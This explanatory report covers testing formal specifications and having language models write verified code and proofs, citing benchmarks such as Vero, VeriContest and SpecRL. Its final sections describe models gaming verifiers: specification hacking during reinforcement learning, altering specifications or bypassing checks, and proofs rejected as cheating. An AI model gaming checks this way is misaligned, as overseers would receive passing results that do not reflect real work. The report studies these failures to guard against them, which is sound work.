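The second and third questions concern the postcondition, and nobody needs a verifier to answer them. The three assertions that can check `split` while it runs are enough. The team writes down some right and wrong results for one call and sees which ones pass all three. For `split(1000, 3)`:

| Result | Three shares | Sum is 1000 | Within one cent | Accepted |
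|---|---|---|---|---|
| [334, 333, 333] | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [333, 334, 333] | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [500, 500] | no | yes | yes | no |
| [333, 333, 333] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1000, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [335, 333, 332] | yes | yes | no | no |

A postcondition that requires only that there be three shares rejects one of the four wrong results, [500, 500]. Also requiring the shares to add up to the correct total rejects [333, 333, 333], which adds up to 999. Adding the one-cent limit rejects the remaining two.

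Both correct results pass. Testing the second is useful because the repaired code always returns the first. A postcondition copied from that code might require the extra cent to go to the first person. The code would still verify, and only the second list would show that the postcondition is too strict.

Each wrong result in the table breaks exactly one clause, which makes it a better test than one that breaks several. For example, the list [999, 0] breaks three clauses because it has the wrong number of shares, the wrong sum and a gap of 999 cents. Any one of those clauses would reject it, so its rejection doesn't show that the other two are in the specification.

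Wrong results that are almost correct are the most useful tests. If someone had typed a limit of two cents instead of one, the postcondition would still reject all four wrong results, including [335, 333, 332], whose shares differ by up to three cents. Testing [334, 334, 332] would expose the mistake, because the postcondition would accept it.

Even a good set of results for one call can miss a fault. Suppose the last clause compares only neighbouring shares:

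|sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁| ≤ 1 for each i from 1 to n − 1

This clause looks like the one-cent limit, but it lets shares that aren't neighbours in the list differ by more than a cent. No result of `split(1000, 3)` can expose the error. The first and last of three shares can differ by two cents while neighbours differ by one only if the shares are a + 1, a and a − 1, in that order or the reverse. These add up to 3a, which can't be 1000. With a total of 999, the weak clause accepts [334, 333, 332], while the correct one rejects it. A team therefore needs results for many different inputs, and soon more than anyone wants to write by hand.

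### Post2Exe

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, automated this check while building a collection of 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications in Verus. A Verus postcondition can contain statements about all numbers in some range, which a computer can't run directly. Their tool Post2Exe turns the postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and a result and returns true or false. It converted 85% of the postconditions. The difficulty comes mostly from features such as statements about all integers, and people reviewed those postconditions by hand.

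The researchers ran a correct program on generated inputs to get right results. To get wrong ones, they had a model write five plausible but flawed versions of each program and used another tool to make small mechanical edits to the code. Where these did not produce enough wrong results, they altered the right results directly. A typical problem had about 270 right results and 2,600 wrong ones.

The procedure found 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the collection, after human experts had reviewed the specifications. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition did not exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

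Altering a correct result does not always make it wrong. Moving the extra cent from the first person to the second turns [334, 333, 333] into [333, 334, 333], which is also correct. A tool that counted every altered list as wrong would report a fault in a correct postcondition, and a team that believed the report would make the postcondition too strict. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), *VeriContest*'s maintainers avoid this where they can by keeping 61 problems whose results need their own judge in a separate set, without tests that use altered results.

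Vempaty and colleagues show why the specification needs testing even when every program has a postcondition. In their pipeline, each proof must refer to a rule in a separate specification. One example rule, `MaxCorrect`, should describe the largest number in a list but requires only that the result is at least 0. The verifier therefore accepts a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

The researchers ran the pipeline on two sets of Rust problems and then tried the verified programs on hidden tests. In the first set, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11.5%) failed. In the second, from *VeriContest*, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. The researchers did not trace the individual failures. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but some failures may have come from the translation of Dafny into Rust, the code around the verified part, or mistakes in the tests.

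The other 1,316 programs in the second set passed the hidden tests. The researchers also checked these programs' specifications, using Post2Exe for the postconditions and comparing the preconditions with the benchmark's own. Only 535 passed. The other 781 had valid proofs but specifications that failed the check. Some of those 781 specifications may be fine, since a precondition can differ from the reference without doing harm. Even so, passing the hidden tests is weak evidence that a program's specification is correct.

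### Testing a contract with the verifier

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, have a way to test a contract without running anything. When a test calls a function, Dafny uses only the function's contract, so it can prove a claim about the result only if the claim follows from the postcondition. A test in Dafny might read:

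```dafny
var s := Split(1000, 3);
assert s[0] + s[1] + s[2] == 1000;
```

The repaired `split` would satisfy this assertion on every run. But if its postcondition has no clause about the sum, Dafny can't prove the assertion and reports an error. The test fails because the contract is incomplete, even though the code is right.

In January 2026, Faria and colleagues tested model-written specifications for 110 small Dafny programs. They removed every precondition, postcondition and invariant, kept the test assertions, and had models write the missing parts. They examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and timeouts. In 7 of these, the function had verified, but the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition. Without the tests, all 7 would have counted as successes.

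One of them was a search that returns the position of an item, or −1 if the item is absent. The model's contract had two clauses:

- If the result is −1, the item is not in the list.
- If the result is 0 or more, the item is at that position.

The code satisfies both, but so does a result of −2. Post2Exe found the same gap in the contract that accepted −9 and −8. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the length of the list fixes it.

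Another attempt at the same function required the result to be the first position where the item occurs, although the description allowed any position. Ordinary assertions can't expose a postcondition that is too strict, because it still implies everything a correct one would. The researchers therefore added assertions that ought to fail. For the list 3, 2, 1, 3, a search for 3 may return 0 or 3, so Dafny should not be able to prove that it returns 0. For `split`, Dafny should fail to prove that the shares are exactly [334, 333, 333]. If a call with n = 0 passes verification, the precondition is too loose.

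The models' contracts were equivalent to the experts' in 106 of the 110 programs. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strict and three had preconditions that were too loose. After the researchers added assertions that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

These were short textbook programs with carefully written tests, and the models had access to the tests while writing the contracts. A model can fit a contract to the tests it is given, so a team should withhold some. An assertion can also fail even when the contract is correct. More than half of the programs needed extra hints, often in the tests, before Dafny could complete a proof.

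### Breaking the code on purpose

Mark Seemann's advice to break code and see whether its tests fail also applies to specifications. Removing the `+ 1` from the repaired `split` brings back the version that loses the remainder, and the verifier should reject it. If the verifier accepts it, the postcondition lacks a clause about the sum, or the precondition is contradictory or too narrow. A tool can make many such edits automatically, so nobody has to think of wrong results one by one.

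Some edits leave the code correct. For example, swapping the two halves of the list gives the extra cents to the people at the end instead of those at the front, which the requirement allows. The verifier should accept this version. If it doesn't, the postcondition is too strict.

A loop makes the outcome harder to interpret. In the version of `split` that adds one share at a time, the invariant is that the first i shares sum to iq + min(i, r). If someone changes the loop so that it always adds q, the invariant is false after the first pass whenever there is a remainder, and the verifier rejects the code. It would reject the code even if the postcondition required only that there be n shares. The team might conclude that its postcondition works, although the invariant caught the error. The next programmer or model to rewrite the function will probably replace the invariant too, leaving only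 the postcondition.

The team can get round this by running the broken function and checking whether the postcondition rejects its output, which is [333, 333, 333] for inputs 1000 and 3. It can also ask a model to write new invariants for the broken code. If the proof then succeeds, the postcondition is too weak.

### Reading the specification back

In the last check, a reviewer who knows the requirement reads the specification, restates it in plain words, and compares that restatement with the original request. The reviewer has to read the definitions because names and comments can mislead. For example, a reviewer who sees that a function satisfies `MaxCorrect` may assume that it returns the largest number.

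*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) describes each entry by what it proves rather than by the textbook theorem it is named after. It also labels each entry as the full claim, a thin restatement of an existing theorem, or something narrower. This is a good habit, though the paper reports that an earlier version overstated how much some of the narrower entries prove.

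How often a formal statement differs in meaning from the original depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 400 statements from mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the translations with the originals, and both judged the translation faithful for only 60.5% of the statements. In a revised version of the paper, which uses 227 statements, the corresponding figures are 87.2% and 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that Lean accepted but the two models did not both judge faithful, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

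The newest models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt at each statement, with no tools. Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83.3% for each. Models then reviewed the 54 translations that the judge had rejected. They classed only 4 as wrong and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge. The textbooks are public, so the models may have trained on them, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Still, the best models no longer show a gap of 29 points on this kind of task. The judge's apparent mistakes also suggest that an older model may be unreliable for judging a newer one.

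People also disagree about such statements. On the difficult cases in the study, any two of the three reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. One statement concerned a non-empty set of matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each one. In the textbook, every matrix in the set is assumed to have an inverse, so the set must contain the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. The Lean version is therefore false, yet one reviewer gave it 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2.

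A careful reader who doesn't know that convention could easily make the same mistake, but anyone who tries the zero matrix will find the fault. Reading the specification works better after the other checks than in place of them. A model can help with the reading but can't replace a human reader. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company and so have a stake in this, cite a study of Verus specifications in which model judges missed a quarter of the failures.

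### Requirements nobody thought to test

If the team allows negative totals, the postcondition for `split` passes every check on single calls but still permits the refund problem, in which the first customer loses a cent and the third gains one. The fault appears only when two calls are compared, so listing right and wrong results for one call can't reveal it. Deliberately breaking the code doesn't help either, because the original code already satisfies the postcondition.

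Vempaty and colleagues say that Post2Exe cannot detect "requirements no test suite happens to exercise". Faria and colleagues' assertions cannot detect them either. Reading the specification back can reveal a missing rule, such as one for refunds, but only if the reader thinks to check for it.

The examples can also share a mistake with the specification. If a model treats dropping an odd cent as acceptable, it would leave out the clause about the sum and list [333, 333, 333] as a correct result, so the examples would not expose the error. They should come from someone who has not seen the specification, or from records such as past bills and complaints. The accounts of a restaurant that has refunded a few bills will include the third customer's extra cent, even if nobody wrote a rule about it.

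## Getting code and proof from a model: the procedure, success rates and cost

Once a team has tested its specification for `split`, it can ask a model for code and a proof that the code meets the specification. The first attempt will often fail, so the usual method is to feed the verifier's errors back to the model in a loop. Kleppmann expects this process to make proofs cheaper.

### The loop

1. A person approves the specification and stores it where the model can't change it.
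2. The model writes the code and its annotations, such as loop invariants.
3. The verifier checks the code against the specification.
4. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and revises the code or the annotations.
5. The loop stops when the verifier accepts the code or when a budget of time, money or attempts runs out.

In Dafny, the version of `split` that adds one share at a time might look like this:

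```dafny
function Sum(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else s[0] + Sum(s[1..])
}

method Split(total: int, n: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires n >= 1 && total >= 0
  ensures |shares| == n
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < n && 0 <= j < n
            ==> shares[i] - shares[j] <= 1
{
  var q := total / n;
  var r := total % n;
  shares := [];
  while |shares| < n
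    invariant |shares| <= n
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < |shares|
                ==> shares[i] == q || shares[i] == q + 1
    invariant Sum(shares) == |shares| * q
                + (if |shares| < r then |shares| else r)
  {
    shares := shares + [if |shares| < r then q + 1 else q];
  }
}
```

The approved part is the `requires` and `ensures` lines and the function `Sum`, because the postcondition depends on what `Sum` means. The model may change the rest. If it could edit the `ensures` lines, it could pass verification by deleting the one about the sum. A fixed rule also makes the task easier for the model, as in the bug study that Help Net Security describes.

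Until recently, a person had to write the annotations. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that this requires a knowledge of logic that most developers have never needed, and proposes a tool that uses language models and a search procedure to write the annotations. Loop invariants are especially hard to find. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, explain that a useful invariant must be *inductive*, meaning that a verifier can check it without looking at the whole program. No algorithm can find one for every loop, but a model can guess one and the verifier can check the guess.

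Retrying is safer with proofs than with random tests because faulty code can eventually pass random tests by luck. A valid proof found on the fiftieth attempt is as good as one found on the first, as long as the specification hasn't changed.

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that hasn't found the right invariant tends to fail in the same way each time. After several similar errors, looking for the cause is better than raising the limit on attempts.

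### Reading a failed proof

A failed proof can have four causes:

| Cause | Example with `split` | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | The loop always adds q | A generated input breaks the postcondition | Fix the code |
| Missing invariant | The invariants don't mention the sum | No input fails, and the verifier proves the invariants but not the postcondition | Add the missing fact |
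| Solver gives up | The proof needs a fact about `Sum` | No input fails, and the verifier times out or rejects something true | Allow more time, then add assertions or a lemma |
| False specification | All shares must be equal and add up to the total | For some permitted input, no result is acceptable | Go back to whoever approved it |

The easiest first step is to run the postcondition as a property-based test. If any inputs fail, the team can take the smallest and try to write an acceptable result by hand. Suppose that input is 1 cent and 2 people, and the code returns [0, 0]. The approved postcondition would accept [1, 0], so the code is at fault. If the postcondition instead required two equal shares that add up to 1, no result would satisfy it, because 2s = 1 has no whole-number solution. The model could then use up its whole budget on a task that no code can complete.

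Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a benchmark of verified software projects, give agents a way to report this. An agent may submit a machine-checked proof that no program f can meet a specification S:

¬∃ f : S(f)

It may also prove that several specifications contradict one another even though each can be satisfied alone. For `split`, one clause might require that the odd cent always go to the first person, and another that it go to the last. While the researchers were building the benchmark, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A company could let its own agents challenge a specification in the same way, without letting them edit it.

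If no input fails, the next clue is where the error occurs. The verifier may be unable to show that an invariant holds before the loop, that each pass preserves it, or that the postcondition follows at the end. When only the last fails, the invariants are probably too weak. An engineer can test this by telling the verifier to assume the suspected missing fact. If everything else then verifies, the proof lacks that fact, and the engineer must replace the assumption with a proof.

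The Dafny code above will probably fail even though it is correct. `Sum` adds up a list from the front, but the loop adds each new share at the back. The verifier therefore needs to know that

Sum(s + [x]) = Sum(s) + x

This is true for every list, but proving it takes induction on the length of the list, which the solver doesn't normally do inside a loop. The model has to state the fact as a separate *lemma*, a small theorem that helps to prove a larger one, and call it in the loop. The proof is short. For an empty list, both sides equal x. For a longer one, removing the first item leaves the same claim about a shorter list.

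A time-out is the hardest failure to interpret because it may occur whether or not the code is correct. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes the routine for code already known to be correct, which is to retry the failing checks with a longer time limit, then add or adjust assertions to guide the prover. Ochem estimated that this would take him several days on one old library, so he gave the work to an AI agent. He is chief product officer at AdaCore, which develops the verification tools he used.

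In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026), the agent stops patching after a set number of failed repairs and compares the theorem, the code and the data types with the original requirement. It rewrites whatever departs from the requirement, or starts a new proof if nothing does. If that also fails, it asks a person for help. Rewriting is sensible for code and proofs but risky for the theorem, because after a failed proof the model may replace the theorem with one that is easier to prove.

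A failed proof can be useful even if nobody completes it. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and *race conditions*, faults that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show that the code is correct.

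### Success on single functions

Published success rates depend heavily on what the model had to prove. Dafny accepted nearly all of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, but most of them had no postcondition. When Amrollahi and colleagues supplied the specifications, slightly older models proved only about one in six of the programs that had passed their tests.

Some newer models do much better on individual statements. In *Vero*, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications while also writing the code. The higher figure doesn't measure progress on the same work, because the tasks are different and many of the specifications are easy. The agents could also run Lean and edit files as they worked.

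The task is harder when the model must also write the specification. Two Lean benchmarks, Verina (189 tasks) and CLEVER (161 tasks), cover specifications, code and proofs. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* that such benchmarks test these stages separately, usually giving the model a correct specification before it writes the code. A model that writes a good specification for half the tasks and verified code for half might succeed at both on anywhere from none to half of them.

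Their own benchmark has 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model must use the specification it wrote, and it succeeds only if the verifier accepts the code and the specification covers the whole requirement. A solver checks coverage by testing whether the model's postcondition implies the required one. A postcondition for `split` that specifies only the number of shares therefore doesn't cover the requirement on their sum. For preconditions, the required one must imply the model's. If the requirement allows n ≥ 1 and the model writes n ≥ 2, it earns no credit because it has excluded the case of one diner.

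Qian and colleagues found that the specifications were a major bottleneck. A more detailed specification did not necessarily produce more verified code, probably because it gave the model more to prove. Results improved a lot when the model first listed each requirement separately and then used the verifier's errors to repair the code. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with this method.

### Whole projects

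*Vero* tests whether agents can write a complete project and prove that it meets its specifications. Ye and colleagues took 43 real projects, 30 in Python and 13 in languages built for verification, and rebuilt selected parts of them in Lean. The projects include blockchain protocols, distributed systems and data structures. In total, agents have 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In one small example, a bank ledger, the specification requires that if an account doesn't yet exist, creating it gives it a balance of zero.

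In one mode the agents wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they only had to prove code they were given. They had 90 minutes per project. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification, since one unproved specification can hide a bug.

| Model | Solved, writing code and proofs | Solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
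| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Every model failed on the same ten projects in both modes. Changing only the effort setting raised the number of projects GPT-5.5 solved from 2 to 27, so a success rate means little unless the budget is also given. Extra time made less difference to the best agent, which had solved 25 of its 27 projects after 45 minutes.

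At the higher setting, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of individual specifications. The projects average 63 specifications each. If each one independently had an 87.3% chance of being proved, the chance of finishing an average project would be 0.873⁶³, or about 1 in 5,000. GPT-5.5 finished 27 of the 43 projects because its failures were concentrated in a few of them. Of the 16 it didn't finish, nine had more than ten specifications left. Ye and colleagues say the remaining specifications usually depend on the same few missing invariants, so proving one might make several others provable.

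The hard specifications need chains of lemmas, each resting on the one before. The proof of `split` needs one lemma about `Sum`, but some proofs in *Vero* need a chain of four or more. *Vero* measured the chains in GPT-5.5's successful proofs, then looked at how the other runs did on the same specifications. When the agents also wrote the code, those runs proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no lemma and 50.6% of those with chains of at least four. Nearly all the completed projects reused lemmas across specifications, while unsuccessful agents tended to tackle each specification separately. Specifications requiring an output to account for every relevant input failed most often, 47.1% of the time.

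The two Claude models, which were weaker than GPT-5.5, wrote no proof for about 78% of the specifications they failed to prove. Both were still writing when time ran out, so more time might have helped. GPT-5.5 had attempted most of the specifications it failed to prove. A third of them failed because the project would not build, and the benchmark's safeguards rejected another 14% as cheating.

In five cases where the agent was free to write the code, it replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithm. The simpler code was less efficient, which the specifications didn't prohibit, so a team that accepts such code should also time it. Agents settled on an implementation early and rarely changed it when they got stuck on the proof, even when different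 code might have been easier to prove.

These results may understate what agents can do, since the test didn't include Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models. The projects leave out most concurrent programs, which are among the hardest to verify.

### A processor interpreter built without human help

Fang and Xiong had an agent build a larger program by itself. The program interprets RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. It reads the 47 basic instructions one at a time and carries out each as a real processor would.

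The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, received each instruction's description from the official manual. It wrote the specifications, code and proofs in Rocq, and another tool translated the code into C++. The work took less than 30 minutes and about 21 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It produced 937 lines of Rocq code and types, 922 lines of specifications and proofs, and 2,848 lines of C++. Another 88 lines of unproved C++ handle input and output. No person reviewed or edited anything during the run.

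One instruction, JALR, makes the processor jump to another part of a program and save the address to return to. The processor calculates the new address by adding an offset to a number stored in a register, one of its small storage slots, and setting the lowest binary digit of the sum to 0. If the register holds 1001 and the offset is 4, the sum is 1005 and the processor jumps to address 1004. If the instruction is at address 2000, the return address is 2004. The agent proved that its code computes both addresses as specified, that the new address is always even, and that the instruction doesn't change memory or any other register.

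Some of these proofs establish less than they seem to. The property for the new address uses the same expression as the code, built from the same helper functions, so an error in the function that reads the offset would make both the code and the specification wrong. The properties about what must not change are better checks because they don't repeat the code.

The interpreter passed all 265 tests, but a model wrote those too. It ran on 98.2 million generated inputs over 12 hours without crashing or hanging, but a run that checks only for crashes wouldn't detect a jump to the wrong address. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can produce a working program and many valid proofs in half an hour. It is weaker evidence that the program follows the RISC-V manual, and tests written by someone else would strengthen it.

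The researchers also ran the task with Dafny, and after 30 minutes the agent had 2,070 lines but no complete proof. Dafny's solver kept timing out with no reason given, so the agent tried one condition after another. Rocq, by contrast, shows exactly what remains to be proved when a proof step fails. Fang and Xiong conclude that Rocq suits agents better. Their explanation is plausible, but they describe only one run with each tool, and the Dafny agent might have finished with more time.

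### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem to prove security properties of existing software. The details below come from press reports of the post.

The libraries all belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, so they already had fuzz tests for Claude to turn into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each one requires that

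for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could not try them all. Claude wrote proofs for 239 test programs covering 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs concern the compiled RISC-V instructions instead of the source code, so they don't assume the compiler translated the source correctly.

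Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total that works out to about 750,000 lines for each test program, far more than anyone could read. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total for the same project at a billion lines. The two totals may count different things, such as finished proofs and everything Claude wrote along the way.

The work also uncovered bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine lists a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a counter in a decompression program that could fall below zero and make the program write outside its permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. Claude repaired the bugs it found and then formally verified the repaired programs.

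Anthropic stresses that the guarantees are limited. They cover only the stated properties and inputs, for programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their library code in a single file. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Most computers that run these libraries use other processors, so they run different compiled code.

A program can also meet this kind of specification and still give wrong answers. The faulty `split` never crashes when n is at least 1, so it would pass even though it loses a cent when it divides 1000 cents among three people.

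EconoTimes says the project took a few weeks, but neither it nor RBC-Ukraine gives a price. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so the 239 programs are the successes, and the success rate can't be calculated without the number of failures. Anthropic has invited others to check the work, which matters because the company sells the model that did it.

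### What proof costs now

| Work | Code | Proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| RISC-V interpreter | 937 lines of Rocq | 922 lines, including specifications | Under 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 on a *Vero* project (median) | 65 lines of Lean | 1,077 lines | Up to 90 minutes |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries | 239 compiled programs | About 180 million lines | A few weeks |

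These projects proved very different things. The seL4 proof shows that a whole operating-system kernel does what its specification requires, while the library proofs mainly rule out crashes. The times in the last three rows exclude most of the time people spent on preparation.

The saving comes from having a machine write the proof, as the amount of proof per line of code hasn't clearly fallen. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 23 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, and GPT-5.5's median figures in *Vero* give about 17. The interpreter needed only about one, but many of its properties closely follow the code.

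Translating existing proofs also takes much less human work than it used to. Theorem says that AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human work. By the company's own estimate, people would have needed 2.75 person-years, though a textbook is tidier than most software.

Experts still have to guide some of this work, though less than before. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed him to manage the formalisation as a whole. Fang and Xiong's agent worked without a human project manager. But *Vero*'s ten unsolved projects suggest that organising a large proof is still difficult, and someone will have to step in when an agent gets stuck.

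The effort needed to decide what to prove has fallen much less. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups want to cut verification from years to hours or days, but that someone must first write down how the software should behave. The fastest projects avoided much of this work. The interpreter had an official manual, the open-source libraries had fuzz tests, and *Vero* had reviewed every specification before the agents started.

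This limits how much time a team can save. Suppose verifying a payment system takes 20 days, including four to write and test the specification. Even if the proof took no time, the job would still take four days, so it could be at most five times faster. For `split`, a model might finish the loop in minutes, but someone still has to ask the restaurant how it wants to handle refunds.

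## Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

A model that writes proofs, like one that writes tests, can misread the requirement and may cheat when the task is hard. A team can still use its proofs, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible options at each. A blind search might try 10²⁰ sequences, but anyone given the right sequence only has to check 20 steps.

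Models search much better than that, but finding the proof is still the expensive part. GPT-5.5's attempts to write code and proofs for the 43 projects in *Vero* cost $2,865 at the higher effort setting, or about $67 per project. Lean can check the finished proofs without a model, and nobody has to read the thousand or so lines of proof in a typical project.

The gap is narrower in Dafny and Verus, where the solver searches for the missing steps again on every check. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated system designs from TLA+ into Verus and had models prove properties of them. When comparing the models, they gave Verus up to 300 seconds per check, because a wrong but plausible proof can keep the solver running far longer than a correct one.

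### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out how to accept a proof from an untrusted author long before language models wrote code. An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine, so running a stranger's program inside it is dangerous. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that each program come with a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof before running the program. A policy might state which parts of memory a program may read or write and how much processor time it may use.

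*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) extended the method to any computer that receives code from an untrusted source. The receiver needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority to check the proof. The proof shows that the program obeys the policy, whoever sent it, while a digital signature only identifies the sender. If someone alters the program in transit, the receiver will accept it only if the proof still holds for the altered version, which means that version also obeys the policy.

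The receiver has to choose the policy, since a sender could choose one that its program already meets. These policies usually cover safety rather than correctness, as the no-crash specifications for the open-source libraries do.

*Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applied the idea to code from language models. In one example, from September 2023, GitHub Copilot completed a function that should have loaded a user's public encryption key, but its code returned the private one.

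In their design, the user picks a safety property from a list, such as a ban on file paths that lead out of a folder. The tool turns this into preconditions on every operation that touches files, and the model must prove that its code meets them. The researchers tried this on one small task, adding a file name to a fixed folder. GPT-4's ordinary Python code would have accepted a name that led outside the folder. With the preconditions, GPT-4 wrote Dafny code that passed verification on the first attempt, for about 11 cents.

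This was a single task, and the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand. GPT-4 also satisfied the verifier by giving its own function a precondition that excludes dangerous names, so the caller has to check the name. Because the model wrote this precondition, the researchers had to confirm that it wasn't contradictory.

### When the verifier's approval is the reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If a verifier gives the score, the model learns to pass the verifier, which it may be able to do without writing the program people wanted.

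In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model this way on programming problems with Dafny specifications. Its average score on problems held back from training rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then examined its answers to five of those problems. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another problem was to compute the area left on a farm measuring a by b. Its specification already contained a function that computed this as ab − a − b + 1, and the model's answer just called that function.

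Both answers earned the full reward, and Tan calls both specification hacking, but only the first would be a problem in production. The second called an existing function that gives the right answer, which is good programming. It was a failure here because the training was supposed to teach the model to write the algorithm. The model didn't alter the specification in either case, because the weakness was already in the task. The study examined only five problems, too few to determine how much of the rise to 58.1% came from such answers.

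Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, revealed little of the solution and weren't trivial. In a new run on these tasks, the score peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The tasks were harder as well as cleaner, so the difference from 58.1% doesn't measure the hacking either.

A later run also penalised cheating. The model scored 1 if its code verified at the first attempt, 0.1 if the code compiled but failed verification, and −0.5 if a detector found that it had changed the specification or bypassed the verifier. Suppose the detector catches a fraction d of such attempts and the rest pass as successes. The average score for one attempt at cheating is then

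(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5d

This is more than the 0.1 for an honest failure unless d is at least 0.6. If the detector missed half the attempts, cheating would therefore score better than an honest failure, despite the penalty.

The incentive is worse when the model writes the specification too. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. A model earned 0.05 for producing a readable program, another 0.15 if the program compiled, another 0.30 if it verified, and up to 0.50 more depending on how many wrong results the specification rejected. A postcondition that is always true would earn 0.50 from the first three stages, while a serious specification that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. The researchers therefore gave zero to trivial specifications, and also to any answer that assumed a fact or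 changed the program.

The main experiments don't isolate the effect of that penalty. The researchers did test the reward for rejecting wrong results by removing it, and the specifications from one small model then rejected 19.1% of the wrong results instead of 22.2%. When they kept that reward but removed the one for verification, the figure rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs passed verification than before the training.

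SpecRL suits code that people already trust, which limits its use on AI-written code. It obtains its wrong results by running the existing program and altering the output. For the faulty `split(1000, 3)`, it would treat [333, 333, 333] as correct and could use [334, 333, 333] as a wrong result. A model trained on such examples would get a higher reward for a specification that preserved the fault. Huang and colleagues say that they measure how tightly a specification describes the program and don't try to infer what its author intended.

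### Shortcuts that *Vero* rejected

Agents also take shortcuts outside training. *Vero*'s grader checks the *axioms* behind each proof, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, and allows only three standard ones. This check rejected 368 results across all the models and both modes.

Most of these results came from a legitimate Lean feature that settles a claim by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check every step. In one project, 28 of GPT-5.5's 53 specifications failed for this reason. Ye and colleagues give the example of a true claim that converting a number to a character and back returns the original number. *Vero* counts these rejections as cheating, but many of the agents probably weren't trying to deceive anyone. Rejecting the proofs was still justified because they rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

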